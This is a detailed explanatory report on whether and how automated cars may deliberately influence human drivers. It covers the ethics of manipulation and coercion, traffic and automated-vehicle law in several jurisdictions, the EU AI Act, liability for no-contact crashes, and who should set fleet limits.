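| Harm | Delay, hard braking or a crash |
| Agency: removing options | The car blocks a lane until the driver leaves it |
| Agency: attaching costs | A driver who holds their speed risks a collision |
| Agency: no consent | Nobody asked the driver |
| Agency: bypassing reason | The car lunges forward and the driver brakes by reflex |
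| Agency: hard to resist | The driver behind cannot drive through the car |
| Privacy | The software works out how fast the driver likes to go, or whether they are distracted |
| Exogeneity | The car's passengers save time at the driver's expense, or the operator gains power over traffic |

None of these reasons proves that an influence is wrong. Employers influence people's choices by offering a salary, and surgeons cause harm in order to heal, yet both can be permissible. Some of the reasons also apply to so much driving that they don't help distinguish good systems from bad ones. Drivers can hardly avoid being influenced by the car in front, and they rarely consent to the cars around them. Removing a driver's options or making them less attractive is a more informative sign, because an automated car can avoid doing either to a particular driver.

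Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note that severe enough consequences in effect remove an option, and that many philosophers call this coercion. When a car pulls in so close that the driver must brake or crash, the driver can maintain speed only in the sense that a robbery victim can refuse to hand over a wallet.

Whether such a move is also manipulation depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* divides the main theories into those that define it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. The driver in the merge example sees the car, understands the danger and brakes, so the car neither bypasses their reason nor tricks them. It applies pressure, but perhaps too much to count as manipulation. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver count pressure as coercion when it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist it. The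 2018 paper on road capacity uses "manipulate" for influencing drivers, but by that standard the word is too mild for this move.

The forward nudge at an intersection is better described as trickery. In the simulation by Peng and colleagues, nearly half of the nudges would come from cars that were about to stop, so drivers who waited for them would be acting on a false impression. Kim and colleagues propose a test: the reasons for an action must still hold if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Their example is an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to arrive sooner. If all ambulance drivers did this, people would start to ignore sirens. The nudge fails the same test because drivers would learn to ignore it if every automated car nudged forward when it meant to stop.

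People can also manipulate someone by giving them good reasons. Moti Gorin imagines an heir who wants a religious man dead and knows the man would not want to live if he stopped believing in God. The heir gives him rational arguments against God's existence, and the man kills himself. The heir appealed only to reason, yet most people would say he manipulated the man. One could similarly object that a car manipulates a driver when it creates a danger and relies on the driver to reason their way out of it.

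Some theories of manipulation also require intention. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) examines Robert Noggle's account, in which an act is manipulative because of what the influencer intends. Software may not intend anything in the human sense, but Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues cite a definition under which a system intends a behavior if it can be understood as planning how that behavior affects an objective. An influence-aware planner meets this definition. They also report that most machine ethicists and policymakers hold the designers or operators morally responsible, so a company cannot avoid the charge of manipulation by blaming its software.

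An approver doesn't have to settle these definitions. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers perhaps the most plausible, manipulation is presumed wrong, but a strong enough reason can sometimes justify it. Even then, getting the same result honestly would be better. Likewise, the developer should not use pressure or coercion if a milder method would work.

### The debate about nudging

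Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use "nudge" for a subtle influence that steers people toward a better choice without forcing them. A cafeteria manager might put the healthier food at eye level, or a surgeon might describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. Some defenders argue that these nudges aren't manipulative because some food has to be at eye level, and the surgeon has to describe the risk somehow.

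Automated cars are in the same position, since each one has to keep some distance and brake at some rate, and both affect the drivers behind. But the encyclopedia has a good reply to the argument from inevitability. A man on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, the fact that a car inevitably affects others doesn't justify every effect its designers might choose.

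One way to identify deliberate influence is to check whether the car would still make the move if the other driver's response didn't matter. Wave damping largely passes this check, since Alanqary and colleagues found that a car can do it well by smoothing only its own driving. Braking in front of someone to make them change lanes fails, since the car has no other reason to brake. Opening a gap for a merging driver also fails, although few people would object to it, so an approver must still judge deliberate influence by its method.

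Of the targeted moves, opening a gap is also the closest to a nudge, because the driver can ignore it, whereas pulling in ahead isn't a nudge.

### The case for permission

Supporters can argue that an automated vehicle may influence drivers without their consent because every driver already influences others without asking permission. This argument works only for influence that a considerate driver would also exert, because a common practice isn't necessarily right. Kim and colleagues call inferring what people ought to do from what they do the naturalistic fallacy. Many people cut others off, for example, but a carmaker could not defend software that did the same by pointing to them.

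Supporters have a stronger argument when they say that any default influences other drivers. Without a wave-damping system, drivers may end up behind cars using ordinary cruise control, which is a worse influence and one they didn't choose either. Opponents have no good answer to this for general settings such as following distance. But they can fairly say that the argument doesn't cover moves aimed at one person, because a car can always leave that person alone.

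The gains may also be widely shared. Someone delayed by one controlled car in the morning may benefit from another in the evening. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) lists smoother traffic and lower fuel use among the reasons that can justify an automated car's behavior. It also lists predictable, courteous and non-threatening driving, so it gives little support to a car that influences people by frightening them.

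Opponents can add that the gains don't always even out, as with someone who merges at the same ramp every morning, and that efficiency cannot justify danger. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) quote Germany's ethics code for automated driving, under which licensing an automated system is unjustifiable unless it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. Saving fuel would not be enough to meet that standard.

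Roads are already managed for the common good. Traffic lights, ramp signals and speed limits delay people every day without their individual consent. But public authorities impose these measures openly and on everyone, and a carmaker has no such authority. This precedent therefore supports public approval of a system, but not a company's right to manage other people's driving on its own.

### The case against

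The first complaint is about intent. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues mention the doctrine of double effect, under which it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as the means. In wave damping, any delay to the drivers behind is a side effect, because the smoothing would be just as useful if they lost no time. When a car blocks a lane, the inconvenience is the means, because a driver who didn't mind slowing down would stay where they were and the move would fail.

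Supporters can reply that a delay lasts just as long whether or not anybody intended it, which is a fair reason not to judge a system by intent alone. But intent still matters because if a car is designed to inconvenience people, its designers have a reason to increase the inconvenience when people don't respond.

Scale is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a merge has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash. A driver who makes it once can reasonably believe that it won't cause one. But a company whose cars make it a million times a year should expect ten crashes, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. Kim and colleagues extend their principle to acts that are bound to interfere with somebody, even if no one can say whom, such as throwing a bomb into a crowd. On that reasoning, a merge that is excusable for one driver can be wrong as a company's policy.

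Supporters can rightly point out that highways and speed limits also lead to predictable deaths, and that a company can correct a whole fleet with one update, which nobody can do with thousands of rude drivers. The fleet's crash rate should therefore be compared with that of careful human drivers, and someone outside the company must be able to demand the update.

Coordination adds to the imbalance of power. Drivers can usually pass one stubborn driver in another lane, but three automated cars side by side can block a three-lane highway. Locke thought a person was worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than under that of 100,000 men acting separately. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues add that power can be objectionable even when nobody uses it, because people remain at the mercy of whoever holds it, so a fleet that could block a highway is a concern even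 if that power has never been misused.

Opponents also object to software that optimizes its moves against a model of the driver. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who treats reasons as "causal levers." An influence-aware planner closely fits this description, since its nested calculation searches for whatever move will produce the desired response. The risk is also unequal. Berzuk and colleagues observe that people expect both parties in an interaction to be similarly vulnerable. A person who cuts in front of someone risks being injured, while an empty robotaxi puts only its operator's property at risk.

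The supporters' best reply is that the same kind of model lets a car be considerate, for example by opening a gap the size a merging driver likes. The objection therefore applies to how a developer uses the model, so an approver should ask about every purpose it serves.

The last complaint is that whoever runs the fleet also decides what counts as a benefit. Wang and colleagues justify blocking a fast driver partly by saying that people are "usually egocentric" and prefer to stay in their lane unless something blocks them. But a driver may have good reasons to stay there, such as an upcoming exit or a dislike of the fast lane, which software that tracks only speed would miss. Independent measurements can show whether drivers save time, but not whether they wanted to save it that way.

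The arguments for permitting influence without consent justify gentle, general influence, such as moderate wave damping, and offers that a driver can decline. They do not justify maneuvers that work by making it dangerous to refuse.

### Should people adapt to automated cars, or the reverse?

A related debate is about whether human or automated driving should change when the two don't fit together. Automated cars tend to follow the rules strictly, while people bend them and drive just well enough to get where they are going. The usual proposal is to make automated cars drive more like people, even if that means breaking some rules. Some philosophers object that cars should not copy behavior that is illegal or wrong, such as speeding. They suggest also considering ways to make human driving more like automated driving, such as fitting human-driven cars with speed limiters, alcohol locks or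 collision warnings.

They expect people to complain that this would take away their freedom, as a Canadian truck driver did in court over a mandatory speed limiter. They reply that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to drive in ways that greatly increase the danger to others. They also argue that if automated driving proves much safer, people who keep driving themselves will have a duty to take extra precautions.

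This argument supports the aim of cars that make people drive better, such as by getting a tailgater to back off. But a car that brakes in front of a tailgater differs from a speed limiter, which works openly, applies the same rule to every driver and doesn't require anyone to react in time. The argument also covers only behavior that people have no right to, so it cannot justify pushing a driver out of a lane they are lawfully using.

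The same philosophers warn against giving people tasks that an average driver couldn't handle. An automated car that pulls in close and relies on the driver behind to brake gives that driver such a task without notice. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* interprets the drawbacks of each way of coordinating humans and machines as a lack of meaningful human control over some part of the system. It proposes keeping people in control while having them do less active driving. Forcing a merge does the opposite, because the driver behind has to brake without having any say in the plan.

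### What people already accept from one another

Human precedents help show which features of influence people tolerate. A speed bump makes speeding uncomfortable, and nobody can refuse it. But it is visible, it treats everyone alike, and residents can ask the local council to remove it.

Police sometimes slow a whole highway by weaving across the lanes with their lights on, for instance so workers can clear debris. For a few minutes, the drivers behind them have nearly no choice but to slow down. People accept this because the officers have legal authority, the lights warn everyone, and there is usually a pressing reason. A private fleet that did the same thing in unmarked cars would restrict drivers just as much but would lack this justification.

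Some towns have run pace-car programs in which residents promise to keep to the speed limit and put a sticker on their cars. These volunteers have no official powers, but they slow the drivers behind them. This is acceptable because they only prevent speeding, which nobody has a right to do, and they do it by driving normally.

The closest precedent for wave damping is the commuter who smooths jams by holding a steady speed and letting a gap open ahead, much as the trained driver in the Arizona ring experiment did. These drivers act on their own judgment and tell no one, yet few would say they need permission. They share any delay they cause, and each affects only a short stretch of road. An automated fleet could drive the same way, but its scale and central control make the case for public approval much stronger.

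Blocking also has a human precedent. Some drivers sit in the passing lane to hold others to the speed they think proper, or straddle two lanes before a merge so that nobody can pass the queue. They often believe they are serving the common good. Other drivers widely resent it, and may respond by tailgating or passing on the wrong side. Developers should expect drivers to resent software that blocks them at least as much.

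### Five tests and five cases

An approver can turn these arguments into five tests:

- **Options:** Can the driver decline without danger?
- **Risk:** Is a crash more likely than it would be around a careful human driver?
- **Gains:** Who benefits, and do the people who bear the burden share in it?
- **Disclosure:** Would the method still work if drivers knew about it?
- **Milder means:** Could a signal, a sign or simply waiting achieve much the same result?

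A move that makes crashes more likely should fail even if it passes everything else, because the people it endangers didn't agree to the risk. The other results need to be weighed together. In the table, "disputed" marks scores on which reasonable people would differ.

| Case | Options left open | Added risk | Who gains | Works if disclosed | Milder means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
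| Opening a gap for a merging driver | All, plus a new one | Low | The merging driver, at a small cost to those behind (disputed) | Yes | None needed | Allow |
| Edging in to make someone yield | All, if the car reliably backs off | Moderate, and high if the driver is distracted (disputed) | The car's passengers | Less and less, as drivers learn to hold firm | Signal and wait | Refuse, except as a slow request that the car can withdraw |
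| Blocking a fast driver so that they change lanes | Fewer | High | The driver, if the software has judged them correctly (disputed) | Probably, but with more resentment | Speed up or move over | Refuse |
| Rearranging traffic for capacity | Fewer, since drivers lose a lane | High if cars brake to move people | Everyone in heavy traffic, though human drivers bear the burden (disputed) | Yes | Lane signs | Refuse by braking; consider signs, with public approval |
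| Acting unpredictably to keep influence | Drivers cannot tell which are safe | High | Mainly the operator | Yes, for the general policy (disputed) | Clear, consistent signals | Refuse |

Opening a gap for a merging driver is open to dispute because it delays the people behind. Someone who is late may resent losing two seconds for a stranger. Most would call it ordinary courtesy, but a car that stopped for every merging driver at a busy ramp would test their patience, so the developer should limit how long the car delays them.

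The risk of edging in depends partly on local custom. Kim and colleagues note that in some parts of the world, drivers enter a main road without waiting for a gap, and drivers already on it expect this and make room. There, edging in may add little risk, while a car that waits for a perfect gap may surprise the drivers behind it. Elsewhere the same move is dangerous because nobody expects it. Custom can change the risk score, but it doesn't make edging in safer for a driver who is looking at a phone.

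People will disagree about blocking mainly when the fast driver is speeding, since some would say that a speeder has no claim to an open lane. The pace-car volunteers suggest a reasonable limit: an automated car may drive at the speed limit and let others wait behind it, but it should not brake below that speed to teach somebody a lesson. Signals would be milder than blocking, but Wang and colleagues consider them fruitless because drivers are too set on their lane. Their simulation is no evidence for that view, because its drivers followed a formula that could not respond to a signal.

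People who care most about total travel time will judge rearranging traffic more favorably than people who care most about the freedom to choose a lane, though both groups could probably accept a sign telling drivers which lane to use. Road authorities already reserve lanes for buses and carpools, so the aim itself is not radical.

Unpredictable behavior shows why disclosure is not a sufficient test. A company could publish how often its cars refuse to back off, and drivers would still yield. That could be considered honest, but on a road the more convincing view is that a published percentage doesn't tell drivers what the car in front of them is about to do. Whichever view an approver takes, the maneuver is too risky to permit.

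Wave damping, the system an approver is most likely to face, rates about the same as opening a gap. Drivers behind the car can usually change lanes, and the method still works when they are told about it. Its weaknesses are the risk from cut-ins and tailgating, which no one has yet measured well, and the delay for people who would prefer to arrive sooner. Retuning ordinary cruise control might also be a less intrusive way to damp waves. An approver who finds the risk acceptable could still reasonably allow only moderate gaps and require the operator to tell the public where the cars are driving and what they are doing.

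## Checking the plan against existing law

Lawmakers have written almost nothing about software that deliberately influences other drivers, so an approver has to work with rules meant for slow drivers, unsafe vehicles and deceptive software. Several of the newest rules were still drafts in early December 2026. Ordinary traffic law is the most useful starting point because it already restricts what one driver may do to another.

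### Slow driving, braking and blocking

Two cars from earlier sections make good test cases. The first absorbs a traffic wave by driving at 15 m/s (34 mph) while the car ahead is still doing 20 m/s, so the gap between them grows from 30 to 110 meters. The second brakes in front of a faster driver to make that driver change lanes.

Tennessee Code's *§ 55-8-154 — Minimum speed regulation* (2026) prohibits driving so slowly as to "impede the normal and reasonable movement of traffic." The copy on FindLaw gives two exceptions, for slow driving that is necessary for safe operation and for compliance with the law. Smoothing traffic is not one of them, so the first car's operator would have to argue that the car does not impede traffic.

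That argument holds when the forecast is right, because the drivers behind arrive no later than they otherwise would. If the wave breaks up before the car reaches it, the car has dropped back 80 meters unnecessarily and delayed everyone behind it by four seconds. A court is unlikely to care about a four-second delay, but a police officer would see a line of drivers behind a car with seven seconds of empty road ahead of it.

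Most European countries, but not the United States, are parties to the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention. Article 13 forbids drivers to impede others by "travelling abnormally slowly without proper cause." This wording is more favorable to the first car than Tennessee's, since easing a jam could be a proper cause.

The gap itself is lawful under both texts because they set a minimum following distance but no maximum. Tennessee forbids following more closely than is reasonable and prudent, and the convention requires enough distance to avoid a collision if the car ahead suddenly stops.

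The second car fits existing law much less well. Nothing on the road requires it to slow down, so Tennessee's safety exception doesn't cover it. Article 17 of the convention bans abrupt braking except for safety reasons. It also requires drivers to make sure, before slowing appreciably, that they can do so without "unduly inconveniencing" others, unless there is imminent danger. Gentle braking would satisfy the first rule but probably not the second, because slowing down works only if it inconveniences the driver behind enough to make them leave the lane.

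Both codes also require drivers to make sure a lane change is safe before they begin it. A car does not meet this requirement if it pulls in ahead of a faster driver and relies on that driver to brake.

Lane rules add limits too. *Establishing speed zones*, guidance from MTAS, a University of Tennessee service that advises the state's cities, gives a minimum speed of 55 mph for the left lane of interstates. Congested traffic often cannot go that fast, but a wave-damping fleet would still be wise to stay out of that lane, as the Nashville cars did. *Tickets for Impeding Traffic and Driving Too Slowly* reports that many states also forbid driving side by side so that others can't pass. Such laws would cover three automated cars that block a highway together.

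Most of these rules apply regardless of why the driver is going slowly. The Norfolk, Nebraska, ordinance *Minimum speed; impeding traffic* is unusual because it forbids vehicles to "intentionally impede" traffic by traveling side by side, except in congestion. Where intent matters, software could make it easier to prove. A person who brakes to annoy someone can claim to have seen a hazard, but a reward function that penalizes another driver's speed is written evidence of what the designers wanted.

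A road authority can also use these rules to help or restrain a fleet. Tennessee's transportation department may set a minimum speed where slow driving consistently impedes traffic, which would limit how much wave-damping cars could slow down. If it instead posted a lower speed limit ahead of a jam, cars keeping to that limit would fall under the second exception because they would be complying with the law.

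### Who answers for a car with a driver in it

Most wave-damping cars tested so far fall outside the rules for automated driving, which cover only systems that perform the whole driving task. Software that controls a car's speed while a person steers counts as driver assistance. Under the United Nations rules on systems that assist with both steering and speed, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control." In practice, drivers using ordinary cruise control also remain responsible.

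A driver in a fleet like Nashville's could therefore get a ticket for a gap that a distant server helped set. The driver could have overridden the software, but could not have known whether the wave it was preparing for was real. An approver should require the operator to explain this to its drivers and to pay any fines they get for following the system.

### What the automated-vehicle rules cover

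The rules for fully automated vehicles generally address the safety of people both inside and outside the car, but they protect people much less consistently against delay and disruption.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Danger to other road users | Delay or disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but its safety principles are a draft | Covered | Through traffic law |
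| UN Regulation 157, on lane keeping | In force | Covered | Steady driving, to avoid confusing others |
| UN Regulation 185, on automated driving | Draft | Covered | No unreasonable disruption |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force for limited uses | Covered | Avoid disrupting the flow of traffic |
| German Road Traffic Act | In force | Covered | Through the traffic code |
| US federal rules | Voluntary guidance under revision | Recalls for unreasonable safety risks | None |
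| Tennessee law | In force | Through traffic law | Through traffic law |

None of these rules distinguishes between influencing human drivers deliberately and influencing them as a side effect. But the UK, EU and German rules all require an automated vehicle to obey local traffic law, so the bans on impeding traffic and unsafe lane changes apply to the vehicle too.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on May 20, 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten principles for judging this and holds vehicles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The consultation closed on September 9. The British Insurance Brokers' Association, BIBA (2026), expects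 the final principles to reach Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarizes parliamentary papers, gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework.

Three of the ten draft principles apply to influencing human drivers. A vehicle should behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly, which would count against random assertiveness and nudging forward when the car means to stop. It should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. It should also interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision. None of the ten principles mentions delay, so any legal objection to a car that blocked people safely and predictably would have to come from traffic law.

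The paper does recognize that automated cars affect how people drive. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that a stricter safety standard could make the cars so cautious that human drivers became more aggressive. But the respondent was arguing about where to set the standard, and the draft doesn't require developers to measure the effect.

The tenth principle could cause trouble for an influence-aware planner because it requires data from human drivers to represent people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This is sensible when the data serve as a standard for the automated car's own driving. But if a developer used the same data to predict surrounding drivers' responses, the planner would never learn how distracted drivers behave.

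**The United Nations.** Many countries accept vehicle approvals granted under UN regulations. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes the regulation's firm requirements, such as not causing foreseeable and preventable collisions, from soft ones, such as driving steadily enough not to confuse others. The regulation has no fixed measure for the soft requirements, and the manufacturer only has to show how its system responds in relevant situations.

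Regulation 185 will cover automated driving more broadly. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30, 2026, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object. According to *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, systems must not create unreasonable risk for their occupants or other road users.

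A separate paragraph, 6.1.2.3, concerns unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes a British proposal to interpret it as allowing an automated car to make others adjust their speed during normal interaction. The examples are using an on-ramp, slowing for a traffic light and waiting to turn. Opening a gap for a merging driver easily fits with these, and gentle wave damping probably does too. Braking to drive someone out of a lane resembles none of them, but under this wording a manufacturer could argue that human drivers do it every day.

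An approver can't yet treat that interpretation as settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date. The guidance will explain the regulation without adding duties.

Another part of the draft guidance would help more with targeted influence. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports a European Commission proposal that tests involving other road users should capture a broad range of their real behavior. Under that proposal, a developer whose vehicle depends on people braking when it merges would have trouble relying only on tests with attentive drivers.

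The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires a fully automated vehicle to signal its maneuvers, anticipate what others will do, and adapt to surrounding traffic, for example "by avoiding disruption to the flow of traffic." The regulation compares the overall risk to occupants and other road users with that of a manually driven vehicle in similar situations. This leaves a loophole, because a planner could make a few drivers less safe and still pass if it reduced risk elsewhere.

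The regulation covers vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated parking. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), is intended to lift the annual limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type, starting with automated parking. The strongest EU protection for surrounding traffic is the amendment's requirement that parking systems, which search for a space at no more than 30 km/h, avoid "any negative effect on safety and traffic flow."

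**Germany.** Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The vehicle's "technical equipment" must be able to follow traffic rules by itself. This translation of the German term comes from *Automated vehicles* (2026), an engineering paper with the same main title as the British consultation. The traffic code is unusually helpful to the people around the vehicle. It prohibits road users from obstructing or inconveniencing others more than the circumstances make unavoidable, and the driver in front may not brake hard without a compelling reason.

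German courts have also convicted drivers of coercion for braking to force the person behind to slow down or stop. Applying this offense to software would be difficult because a court would have to find a person with the necessary intent, perhaps an engineer or manager who knew what the car would do. But if a company designed a car to push drivers out of a lane, prosecutors would probably look at the design documents.

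In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, while the states regulate how people drive them. No federal standard covers how an automated car should treat the drivers around it. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, can order a recall if a vehicle poses an unreasonable safety risk, so it could act against a planner that caused crashes but not one that only delayed people.

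NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance, and the public can comment until July 31, 2027. An October 2026 summary from GlobalAutoRegs lists possible topics, including emergency responders and crashworthiness. None is specifically about traffic flow or influence on other drivers, though "behavioral competencies" could include both.

The United States also takes part in a parallel UN text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that participating countries are expected to start incorporating such a text into their own rules or give notice that they cannot. Regulation No. 26 would not bind American manufacturers until NHTSA adopted it.

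A 2017 Tennessee law treats a fully engaged automated driving system as the driver for liability purposes. California has stronger tools because its Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict a company's permit, as it did with Waymo in November. Both states still depend mainly on traffic rules that an officer applies to one car at a time.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act seems at first to address influence directly. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes Article 5(1)(a), which bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behavior. The ban has applied since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

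The ban applies only when all of its conditions are met. The system must use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make one they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series calls this a high threshold but adds that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate.

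| Move | Manipulative or deceptive? | Impairs an informed decision? | Significant harm through that decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave damping | No | No | Unlikely |
| Pulling in so that a driver must brake | Probably not, since the driver sees the danger | Probably not | Possible |
| Nudging forward when the car plans to stop | Yes, arguably | Yes | Usually a few lost seconds |
| Varying at random whether the car backs off | Disputed | Arguably | Possible |

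The ban fits driving poorly because it targets hidden influence, and the most dangerous moves are often the least hidden. The nudge is more deceptive than those moves but less likely to meet the ban's harm condition. In Peng and colleagues' simulation, the collisions happened when drivers ignored the nudge and went anyway, so the harm did not come from a decision the nudge had distorted.

Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A car that tests whether someone is distracted would not be exploiting a vulnerability on that list.

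Even a move that met every condition of the Article 5 ban might be exempt because the software is part of a car. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's articles, not including Article 5, apply to high-risk AI in products covered by certain other EU laws. Those laws include the ones on vehicle type-approval, the process by which authorities approve a model before sale. Software that steers and brakes a type-approved car probably falls in this category because it is a safety component that an outside body has to assess.

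Opponents of a system could cite the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Inside Privacy reports that, under these guidelines, using a high-risk system may sometimes be a prohibited practice. Opponents could also argue that lawmakers can't have meant to allow manipulation by cars while banning it everywhere else. But guidelines cannot override the Act, and the wording of Article 2(2) favors the manufacturer.

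The exclusion may not cover a central server that sends target speeds to a fleet, because the server is not part of any type-approved vehicle. Article 5's ban could then apply to the server, though ordinary wave damping would not meet the ban's conditions. A simple hand-written rule such as FollowerStopper may not count as AI under the Act, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output. An approver should therefore not rely on Article 5 to stop a harmful planner.

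### When an influenced driver crashes without contact

Suppose an automated car pulls in 15 meters ahead of a faster driver. The driver brakes hard, a third car hits them from behind, and the automated car drives on undamaged.

In the United States, the injured driver can sue even though the automated car touched nobody. They would have to show that the car's operator was careless or its software was defective, and that this caused the crash. Tennessee divides the loss by fault. If a jury assigned 20% of the fault to the injured driver, 50% to the driver behind and 30% to the operator, the operator would owe $30,000 of a $100,000 loss. An injured driver who bears at least half the fault receives nothing, so the operator has good reason to argue that an attentive person would have braked sooner.

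Other countries make the first step easier. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable without proof of carelessness if the way the vehicle moved contributed to the crash, even without contact. The vehicle's mere presence nearby is not enough. In Britain, a 2018 law makes the insurer liable for an accident that an automated vehicle caused or partly caused while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

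New EU product-liability rules apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. They treat software as a product and let courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes a case excessively hard to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once the injured person has shown that it is likely. This should help people who crash because of a planner they know nothing about.

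But an injured person first has to know that an automated car was involved. When an unknown vehicle causes a crash, Tennessee lets drivers claim on their own uninsured-motorist cover only if there was physical contact or clear and convincing evidence from someone outside their car. In October 2026, Japan proposed technical requirements for a lamp that would mark cars driving themselves, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The lamp was meant to increase public acceptance and make enforcement easier, but it would also help witnesses recognize automated cars.

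The car's own records may be no help. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires the system to record events such as a detected collision or the start of an emergency maneuver. The system must store a completed lane change only if one of a few such events follows within 30 seconds. If the car changes lanes smoothly and a crash happens behind it, the required record may omit both.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order, first issued in 2021, used a better test. It counted a vehicle as involved if its steering, braking or acceleration allegedly contributed to another vehicle's crash, whether or not the two vehicles touched. An approver in the United States should check that the order still applies to the operator. The draft UN guidance is less clear, because it calls for a root-cause analysis when a collision during the manufacturer's testing "involves" the automated system, and a manufacturer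 could read that word as requiring contact.

To settle whether the software caused the crash, investigators would need:

- the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles for at least 30 seconds before it
- video showing signals, brake lights and anything else the driver may have reacted to
- the moves the planner considered and the response it predicted for each
- the exact software version and the weights in its reward function

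With these, they could replay the encounter with the planner no longer expecting the driver to make room. If the car then waits instead of pulling in, that expectation caused the original merge. The prediction would also show whether the developer expected hard braking. This method is less reliable for systems that use one large AI model for everything from sensing to steering. In a paper for the UN working group, Japan warned that such systems can make results hard to reproduce and root causes hard to find.

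Wave damping raises a different problem, because its harm may show up only in statistics. Suppose a fleet increases crashes on a highway from 100 a year to 110, as more people tailgate and cut in. The chance that the fleet caused any particular crash is:

(110 − 100) ÷ 110 = 9%

A civil court generally requires an injured person to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Without other evidence, each of the 110 injured drivers would lose, even though the fleet caused ten of the crashes. On statistics alone, the fleet would have to more than double the number of crashes before anyone could win. Lawsuits are therefore a poor safeguard against small risks spread over many people, so someone has to compare crash rates for the whole highway.

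### What to check before approval

An approver can use the following questions to decide where a plan needs legal advice:

- Does the car ever slow down, brake or change lanes only to make another driver react? If so, does local law treat that as impeding, unsafe driving or coercion?
- How late are the drivers behind if the traffic forecast is wrong?
- Is the system driver assistance or automated driving, and who pays the fine if it breaks a traffic rule?
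- Which draft rules could take effect during the planned service, and would the system comply with them?
- Do the car's records cover crashes and near-crashes behind it, and can an injured person obtain them?
- Does the operator's insurance cover crashes without contact?

Under current law, a car that opens a moderate gap and slows gently is probably legal in most places, while one that brakes to make another driver move is probably not. The law's largest omission concerns fleets. An officer can ticket one car for blocking traffic, and a court can decide who caused one crash, but neither is responsible for noticing that a thousand cars with the same software each slightly delay or endanger the people behind them. The automated-vehicle rules require some monitoring of a fleet's safety, but they don't cover wave-damping cars with a person at the wheel.

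## Deciding who sets the limits and how they are enforced

Existing law doesn't specify how far a fleet may slow the traffic behind it, so someone has to decide. In the Nashville test, the central speed planner set the target speeds. Whoever controls such targets also sets the pace for drivers who never joined. Wang and colleagues, who designed the planner, compare the controlled cars to border collies, which get a flock through a gate by controlling how tightly the sheep bunch together.

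Suppose an operator lowers the controlled car's target speed from 40 to 35 mph where traffic could have gone 40. Each mile then takes 103 seconds instead of 90. If 24 drivers are stuck behind the car, together they lose about five minutes per mile, while the person in the controlled car loses 13 seconds.

### Five candidates for setting the limits

| Who decides | Case for it | Conflict of interest | What it can know | What it can enforce |
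|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer or fleet operator | Understands the software and can change it quickly | Its customers sit in its cars, not behind them | Whatever its own cars record | Limits on its own cars |
| Passenger or driver | Bears the consequences, and often the legal responsibility | Wants a quick and comfortable trip | What they can see from the car | Can switch the system off |
| Road authority | Answers for everyone on the road | Gets credit for good traffic figures and may defend its own projects | Traffic in every lane, where it has sensors | Speed limits and, where the law allows, permits |
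| Legislature | Voters can replace it | Lobbying, and drivers from elsewhere have no vote | Little about any particular road | Bans, fines and duties to report |
| Technical standards body | Has expertise and can set one rule for every brand | Manufacturers often supply the experts | Test results that its members share | Nothing, unless a law or contract adopts the standard |

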